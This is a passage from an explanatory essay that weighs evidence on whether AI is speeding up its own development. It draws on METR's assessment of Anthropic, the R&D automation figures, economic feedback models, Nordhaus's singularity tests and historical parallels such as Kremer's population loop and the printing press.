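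Even if all of Google's claims are right, the effect on the feedback loop is modest. Saving six weeks on a chip that takes three years shortens the project by about 4%, and only if nothing else delays it. Wire that is 6% shorter somewhat reduces the chip's power use and signal delay, but it doesn't make the chip 6% better at designing its successor.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, covers more steps. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google reported three results that bear on the loop:

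- a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity;
- a 23% speed-up of one important calculation in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, which cut total training time by 1%;
- a simpler arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, though Google's technical report says that ordinary synthesis software found the same simplification independently.

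Google reported these figures itself, but they are more direct evidence of feedback than most of the evidence on chip design, because they measure how much an AI system improved the training and hardware behind AI. The gains are small. At the pace of Moore's law, chips improve by 0.7% in about a week and by 1% in about ten days. To keep the loop going, a 1% saving in training time would have to lead to another saving of at least 1%, and Google's figures cover only the first round.

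AlphaEvolve's effect on engineers' time may matter more. Google said the system cut the work of speeding up such calculations from months of expert effort to days of automated experiments. If that held for many tasks, it would speed up the slow step in this loop, which has been human work. But the method only works when a computer can score the results quickly and reliably, as it can with a calculation's running time. Finding out whether a new chip architecture is good may take years.

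Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to automate all of chip design and use the resulting chips to train AI that is better at designing chips. The easiest way to judge its success would be to track how much time and how many engineers each successive chip takes.

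## AI assistants in AI research

Researchers at Anthropic use its Claude models to write code and run experiments for the next Claude model. This fits the feedback argument more closely than any earlier case. The people who use the tool also build it, as in Engelbart's group, but Engelbart's software couldn't plan an experiment or interpret the result.

The loop also repeats quickly, because AI researchers can use a new model as soon as its training ends, whereas chip designers wait years for a new processor. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

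An AI assistant can do more of a researcher's work than a search engine can. It can write a program, run it, explain why it fails and suggest what to try next. Some of this used to be hidden labour. So p, the share of the work that the tool speeds up, could keep rising towards 1, where augmentation ends.

### Where augmentation becomes automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale the index uses, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task while a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, develop and test a solution,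 and put it into use with nobody involved.

Augmentation ends somewhere inside AL4, which covers both supervisors who understand the work and sometimes reject it and those who approve whatever arrives.

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, and none was at AL5. Anthropic had its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements.

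The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the whole job would get done 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with the AL3 work, or smaller, because people need time to write instructions and check results.

### From faster coding to finished software

The best-known early experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein (2025), at the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistaken belief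 still matters, because many later figures come from asking people how much faster they work.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial of how AI affects developers' speed. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the margin of error for both groups included no effect.

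METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. As the tools became more useful, it was harder to find developers willing to work without them. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the trial held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Some also ran several agents at once while doing something else, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

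Larger studies avoid some of these problems by counting what programmers produce. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, doubled under a mandate to use AI. The mandate helps the study because reluctant programmers use the tools too. But pull requests vary in size, and some may be useless.

In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The bottleneck formula can explain a gap of this size. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula implies that coding is about 36% of the work that goes into a release. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build,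 test it and fix what went wrong.

A better AI model comes even later in the chain than a software release. We need evidence from inside the laboratories to find out whether AI assistants help people build better models sooner.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Most of that evidence comes from the AI laboratories, which have an interest in how it looks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

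In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had strong doubts about an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

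Some of Claude's work is hard to express as a speed-up. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were presumably worth having, but they did not save Anthropic four years, because nobody would have spent that long on them without Claude.

The company's tests show more directly what Claude can do in research. In one test, each new model gets a program that trains a small AI model and must make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Like AlphaEvolve's tasks, this one suits AI because a computer can score every attempt.

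Choosing a direction is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers, because the test includes only moments when they had chosen badly. The improvement between models is more informative, if the judge is reliable.

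Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open research problem: whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. That last limitation matters a lot for a feedback loop, because a discovery has to work in the next full-scale model to speed up the next round of research.

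People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. Anthropic argues that progress can accelerate anyway, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does nearly all of this work, each researcher can direct much more of it.

Human attention already shows signs of running short. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Even an infinitely fast agent would shorten such a session by only about a fifth. The waiting is not all lost time if the person is directing other agents, but nobody can direct an unlimited number. Setting up and supervising AI also grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

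Code review has also become a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic has responded by having Claude review code. The company estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This supports Yudkowsky's point that intelligent agents work on whatever is slowing them down, though the review would have missed the other two-thirds of those bugs.

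OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting priorities. Such a system may still need a lot of human help. Help Net Security reported that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

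### An outside look at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup of more than 2 times plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators.

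METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on any laboratory's feedback loop. From mid-August to late October, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff.

Its main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused this. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty, and researchers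 mostly used AI as an assistant rather than a replacement.

Other explanations had looked reasonable a few months earlier. When Mythos Preview scored unexpectedly well in the spring, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or made an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can raise scores quickly without making researchers faster.

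The unreleased internal models are evidence against a single jump with Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit that pattern, but the public and internal models together do not. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

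The measurement could err in either direction. The tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, which would make later growth look better. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed up progress more than the figures suggest.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision by arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI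 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points.

Staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Progress sped up much less. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The two figures are consistent under the bottleneck formula if AI speeds up about 45% of the work by a factor of 12 and the rest not at all. In that case, even an assistant that did its 45% instantly would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI.

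But METR did not see significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, which makes such a low ceiling unlikely. It is more likely that the staff overestimate their speed-up, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or that the share of work AI speeds up is still growing. METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

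### How strong is the feedback?

A doubled rate of progress is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the loop would keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI research is to that point. Their basic model has two production functions, which are equations that relate what goes into a process to what comes out:

1. Researchers and AI systems together improve algorithms, the methods for training and running AI.
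2. Better algorithms and more training compute together produce more capable AI systems, which return to step 1.

The model measures algorithms by their efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability. On one measure, efficiency improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With staff and computing power constant, progress accelerates if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

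Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The product of the terms is the gain, k, and the threshold is the same as in the growth law.

The return to research is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. For the effect of algorithms on capability, they use 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. They infer this from the effect of training compute on the ECI, assuming that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way.

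The remaining term, the effect of capability on research, is the hardest to measure. Reaching the threshold would require each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If the benefit grew from nothing to the fourfold improvement that Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%, which makes k about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

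The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. The first row below follows their calculation, and each of the others changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | k |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes research 4 times as productive, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI makes research only twice as productive | 4% | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human labour, which is a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
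| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year | 9% | 1.2 |

All of these assumptions are defensible. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and computing power much of the rest. The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers every stage of making a model, while the threefold figure covers only the first and largest stage of training.

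The bottom row is above the threshold, but it depends on the staff's fourfold estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, and on the assumption that research effort only tripled. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If this is now making research effort grow much faster, the return to research is lower than in the table. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

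A k of 0.56 would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback, close to the acceleration METR measured. So Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast while its feedback loop remained well below the threshold.

A single large gain in productivity could also double the speed of progress temporarily. With a return to research of 1, a permanent doubling of research effort would double the speed at first, but it would fall back as further improvements became harder to find. Algorithms would end up about twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which is a lead of seven or eight months if efficiency triples each year. To keep up the doubled speed, research effort would have to grow ninefold each year instead of threefold, so AI's contribution would have to keep multiplying.

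The staff's latest estimates suggest that their productivity gain might reach the 15% threshold. It would if their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and the new model scored no more than about five ECI points higher. But the estimates come from informal Slack polls, and people feeling that they work twice as fast is weak evidence that research effort doubled.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how real acceleration could fade. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others. For example, if low-level code already uses half of what the hardware can do, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Once AI has used up such improvements, the slower parts of the work determine the pace. AI could also become very good at research tasks with checkable answers without improving much at messier work elsewhere. The loop would then speed up AI research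 but affect the rest of the economy far less.

### Could software alone run away?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, think AI research could create a feedback loop once AI systems do all of it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they assume that the number of chips stays constant. More efficient software lets those chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. The process accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. They consider this plausible, based on the history of software.

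Fully automated research would differ from today's mostly in how much AI capability speeds it up. When people do much of the thinking, a more efficient model speeds up only part of the work. If AI did all of it, doubling efficiency would roughly double the number of AI researchers, and k would about equal the return to research. By the estimates above, that return is 1 if algorithms improve threefold each year and 2.1 if they improve tenfold. Full automation would therefore put the loop near or above the threshold, unless something else held it back.

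Limited computing power is the most likely obstacle. AI researchers need to test their ideas, usually by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products. If a million AI researchers had to share the existing chips, most would probably spend their time waiting to use them.

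Eth and Davidson reply that the researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models and make each one more efficient. Using smaller models would help if the results applied to large ones. But Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms would stop helping once there was too little training compute to benefit from them. Claude's discovery about supervising stronger models is a small example of the same difficulty, since it worked in the experiment but not cleanly at full scale.

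Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, using data on spending and staff at leading laboratories. In one version of their analysis, researchers could replace computing power fairly easily. In another, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, researchers could hardly replace it at all. An intelligence explosion looks possible on the first result and very unlikely on the second, and they could not tell from the data which was right.

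Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which models become essential to building their successors but part of the gain is lost to friction each time. For example, many agents working in parallel may repeat one another's work. This would be a low λ in the growth law. Engineers could make large and lasting gains this way without a runaway loop.

Naam, who had used Intel as his example in 2010, returned to the subject in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He read AI systems' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Two months later, METR found rapid acceleration at Anthropic, but this doesn't necessarily contradict him, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Models could be getting much better at those while improving little at the less clearly defined problems that researchers face.

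Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that more analysis of past data won't resolve the dispute. Staff, computing power and algorithms have all grown together, so their effects are hard to separate. A laboratory could instead randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. If teams with twice the labour and the same computing power advanced almost twice as fast, a software explosion would look much more likely. If they advanced hardly any faster, computing power would be the bottleneck.

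Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could vary the amount of AI labour instead. The result might soon be out of date, because each new model could change how much AI contributes and how large an experiment must be to be useful. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

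## How a runaway loop would show itself in the data

The surest way to detect a runaway loop would be to stop adding researchers, money and computing power and see whether progress kept speeding up. Nobody is known to have tried this on purpose, since anyone who believed in such a loop would want to invest more in it. The available evidence is therefore weaker, and some of it is much weaker than it appears.

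### Five kinds of evidence

This list runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. People do a task faster or better with the tool. This rules out a useless tool, but the task may have nothing to do with building tools.
2. Researchers who use the tool produce more papers, patents or programs. This rules out the possibility that the time saved gets lost before it affects their output, but the extra output may be worth little.
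3. Research productivity rises, so that a field makes more progress for the same effort. This rules out extra spending as the whole explanation. One good tool could still have caused it, and only once.
4. The gain recurs. People use the tool to build a better one, which then speeds up work on its own successor. This rules out a one-pass improvement and makes it possible to estimate the gain, k.
5. Progress speeds up through several generations of tools while researchers, money and computing power stay constant. This rules out rising inputs altogether. A lucky breakthrough could cause one jump, but hardly a whole series.

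Most of the studies so far provide only the first two kinds of evidence. Trials of search engines and coding assistants measured speed at a task, and the patent libraries raised output. Research productivity fell in chips, where the records make it possible to test. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is stronger evidence, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But other inputs to AI research have also been growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025.

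The share of research that AI does is not one of the signs of a runaway loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater AI participation doesn't by itself show a sustained cycle of improvement, and that improving one component may not improve a system's general research ability.

Fast progress isn't on the list either. Suppose that four industries are each improving their tools by 2.7% a year on the day they stop hiring. In the growth law, if the number of researchers is constant, a growth rate of g changes after t years to

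g / (1 + (1 − φ − βλ) · g · t).

With λ at 1 and φ at −1, as in the earlier worked example, the four industries develop like this:

| How much tools help researchers (β) | Growth when hiring stops | Growth 25 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% a year | 1.1% a year |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.3% |

On the first day, these industries' progress would look the same. After 25 years, the runaway loop in the bottom row would be obvious, but weak feedback would still be hard to detect because the top two rows would differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

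### The materials study that MIT disowned

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to offer unusually good evidence of AI speeding up research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists access to an AI tool for designing materials, in an order chosen at random. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that new product prototypes rose by 17%. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

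Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and *Nature* covered it as news. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked the economists how the tool worked and how the company could have gained so much from it. They couldn't resolve his doubts and reported them to MIT. In May the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

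The paper had features that careful readers look for, including a randomised design and several measures that agreed with each other. But its results all depended on data from one unnamed company, and almost nobody else could examine that data. The paper also confirmed what many people already expected, which probably made them less likely to ask how a student had obtained it.

Even if the results had been real, they would have been evidence of higher research output, not of a feedback loop. The scientists were designing materials, and the paper did not track whether any of those materials led to a better AI tool. People who cited it as a sign of general acceleration were wrong both to trust the results and about what those results would have implied.

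### Six tests in national statistics

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for an economic singularity in American national statistics, which are hard for one person to invent. He defined this as growth of more than 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) sets out the model and the tests in full, and the published version appeared in an economics journal (Nordhaus, 2021).

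The model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers, software and the like). The outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute one for the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If computers get cheaper and firms buy so many more that computers' share of total costs rises, the elasticity is above 1. If the share falls, it is below 1.

If the elasticity stays above 1, information capital eventually accounts for nearly all production. The economy then invests part of its output in more information capital, which also gets more productive every year, so growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity stays below 1, computing becomes so cheap that its cost to firms is negligible, and the slow growth of labour limits the growth of the whole economy.

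In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the elasticity is 1.25, labour is constant and information capital gets 10% more productive each year. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, even though workers receive almost none of the total income.

He derived tests from the model and applied them to data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015:

1. Is the elasticity above 1? Earlier studies put it anywhere from 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948 to 2014 was about 1.1, or 0.7 if he allowed for a long-run bias in technology. He called the result ambiguous.
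2. Is productivity growth rising? It peaked in the 1950s, and total factor productivity grew by only 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. This test was negative.
3. Is capital's share of income rising? It had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives 80% of income, which this trend would reach around 2100, give or take 20 years. This test was weakly positive.
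4. Is capital growing faster and faster relative to output? The ratio of capital to output was falling slowly, so this test was negative.
5. Is information capital becoming a larger share of all capital? Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 4.6% of private assets in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012, but information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7%. Nordhaus counted this as weakly positive, with the singularity more than a century away.
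6. Are the statistics missing the gains? If statisticians underestimated how fast computers were improving, airlines and factories that used them would seem to be producing more from the same inputs. Measured productivity in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by almost 8% a year from 1987 to 2014, but no general acceleration appeared elsewhere. This test was negative.

He also considered whether consumers might drive growth by spending a growing share of their money on goods whose prices were falling fast. If they did, the economy would at most grow as fast as its fastest-growing sector, which falls short of a singularity. In fact, industries with rapidly falling prices tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending.

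All three main measures have recently moved towards a singularity, though not very far. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business grew by roughly 2 to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. But growth was just as fast during the internet boom around 2000.

Labour's share of income in the nonfarm business sector fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus counts all remaining income as capital's share, which was therefore about 46%. At the rate of increase he used, capital's share would reach 80% in the late 2090s.

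Investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025, according to the economist Jason Furman. That is more than a fifth of private fixed investment, a much larger share than Nordhaus found in the capital stock, partly because firms have to replace computers far more often than buildings. Investment in information technology was roughly as high relative to GDP at the peak of the dot-com boom and fell soon afterwards.

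Capital's share can also rise for ordinary reasons. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that in a competitive economy, automation can reduce labour's share while raising wages, as long as labour's share starts above a certain level. So a falling labour share together with rising wages would fit Nordhaus's singularity but not be good evidence for it.

The tests have a more basic limitation, because Nordhaus's model leaves out feedback into tool-building. In the model, computers improve by a fixed percentage each year no matter how good their designers' tools are, and growth accelerates through investment and the replacement of workers. Negative results are therefore stronger evidence against an approaching economic singularity than against a loop inside a laboratory or the chip industry. The model is also mainly about replacement. If people still have to do part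 of every job, as augmentation assumes, the elasticity is more likely to be below 1, in which case cheap computing can't make growth run away.

### Would the economy show it in time?

The main objection to such data is that they would show a runaway loop late. AI could speed up AI research for years before hospitals, builders and schools worked much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers and METR's findings could both be accurate, because the executives were describing ordinary firms and METR was studying a company that builds AI.

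The past may also be a poor guide to the elasticity, which Nordhaus notes need not stay constant. His data come from decades in which computers could replace a bookkeeper's arithmetic but not an engineer's planning. If AI can do a much wider range of work, the elasticity could rise, and extending a straight line through the old data would then give the wrong date.

A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, similarly objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. The commenter still considered the tests evidence against a singularity soon and, based on economic arguments alone, would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%.

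A loop's effects on economic growth could arrive late, so weak growth doesn't prove that no loop exists, but the possible delay isn't evidence for one. Anyone who relies on the delay should also say how long it could be, because otherwise no economic figures could count against the loop.

### When more people meant more ideas

Growth has accelerated for a very long time once before. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained this with a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the same land feed more people, and those people have still more ideas. If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. If food limits the population, then the population's own growth rate is also proportional to its size:

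dP/dt = c · P².

P is the population and c is a constant. This is the first section's equation, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Kremer found that it fits population estimates for most of human history fairly well. Growth was extremely slow when there were a few million people and much faster when there were a billion.

Estimates of prehistoric population are largely guesswork, so Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated several groups of people. On his theory, the groups with more land and people should have developed faster. By 1500 there were nearly five people per square kilometre in Europe, Asia and Africa, about 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out. The ranking fits his theory, but there are only a few cases, and these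 places also differed in climate and in their native crops and animals.

The loop weakened in the 1960s, when world population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year. Growth has since fallen below 1%. It slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because they ran out of ideas or food. More wealth therefore no longer led to more people. Even if families had stayed large, the population could not have become infinite, because each turn of the loop takes a human generation and Ord's theorem requires the time per turn to shrink towards zero.

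This is the best evidence that a feedback loop including people can accelerate growth for thousands of years. But Kremer's loop worked by adding researchers, whereas augmentation is supposed to make each researcher more productive. With a constant population, the loop would have produced no acceleration.

It also shows that an input counts as "outside" only if the loop doesn't produce it, and Kremer's loop did produce population. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. A test that held money constant would miss this loop. But AI laboratories still get most of their budgets from investors who expect future profits, so rising budgets don't yet show that AI is paying for its own improvement.

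In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar equation, which allowed for random fluctuations, to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC. In his median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. He took this as a sign that the model must break down at some point. Growth in recent decades has already been slower than the model predicted.

The commenter on the forum thought Roodman's model should account for the tendency of slow periods to follow one another, which would delay any takeoff by at least 20 to 40 years. They also thought population growth could plausibly explain the historical acceleration. If so, there is no reason to expect the acceleration to resume unless machines make up for the slowdown in population growth.

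### Printing presses

Printing is the closest historical parallel to search engines and digital libraries. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with otherwise similar cities that did not. Over the next century the cities with presses grew 60% faster, although they had not been growing faster before.

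Printers might have chosen cities with good prospects, which would produce the same result. To account for this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had developed his press around 1450. The technique was secret at first and spread outwards with the people who had learned it, so cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. This method gave an even larger effect.

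Yet, as Dittmar notes, economists had found no sign that printing affected the growth of whole economies. Some of the gain may have come from people and trade moving from one city to another. As with the patent libraries, the comparison would also leave out any gain that all the cities shared.

Printing probably helped cause the scientific and industrial revolutions eventually, but the direct feedback into printing was weak. Printers worked with much the same wooden hand press for three and a half centuries, until about 1800, when iron presses and then steam power arrived.

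### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge listed signs that people should see before the singularity. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, until a steadily smaller elite did the truly productive work and lasting technological unemployment set in. Ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would soon seem ordinary. Science-fiction writers already found it hard to imagine the future beyond a few decades, and he expected people in other creative fields to have the same difficulty.

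The first sign is partly present. Software now does work that only trained programmers could do a few years ago, including most of the coding at Anthropic. But the number of researchers in the chip industry and at AI laboratories has grown instead of shrinking to a small elite. This isn't conclusive, because a company may want more researchers when AI makes each of them more productive. A laboratory that stopped hiring and kept speeding up would be a better sign of a loop that no longer needs extra people.

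Ideas and tools spread faster than they used to. By Sitaker's estimate, Engelbart's innovations took decades to spread, while ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Faster spread shortens each turn of the loop but doesn't change how much each new tool helps people build the next, so a loop with k = 0.2 would just fade sooner.

Vinge also thought that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. If he was right, symptoms in the wider world would give little warning, so people would have to measure the loop itself.

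### Measuring the loop itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a way to do this for AI research. His measure, R, is the same thing as the gain, k, but he breaks it into three parts:

R = strength of feedback × share transmitted / rising difficulty.

Strength is how much a better AI could raise research productivity if there were no bottlenecks. The share transmitted is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and the other steps between an idea and the next model. Rising difficulty is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 2%, 40% of that gain reaches the next model, and each 1% improvement makes the next one 1% harder to find. R is then 2 × 0.4 / 1 = 0.8.

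In Burtsev's basic model, a laboratory that doubles its research budget makes faster progress, but R stays the same because spending isn't in the formula. A laboratory can therefore progress quickly with R below 1, or have R above 1 while its progress still looks ordinary.

The second case can last for years. The delay between an improvement and its effect on later research limits how fast the loop can grow. With a six-month delay, the extra progress would take at least about 3.6 years to double if R is 1.1, but could double every six months if R is 2.

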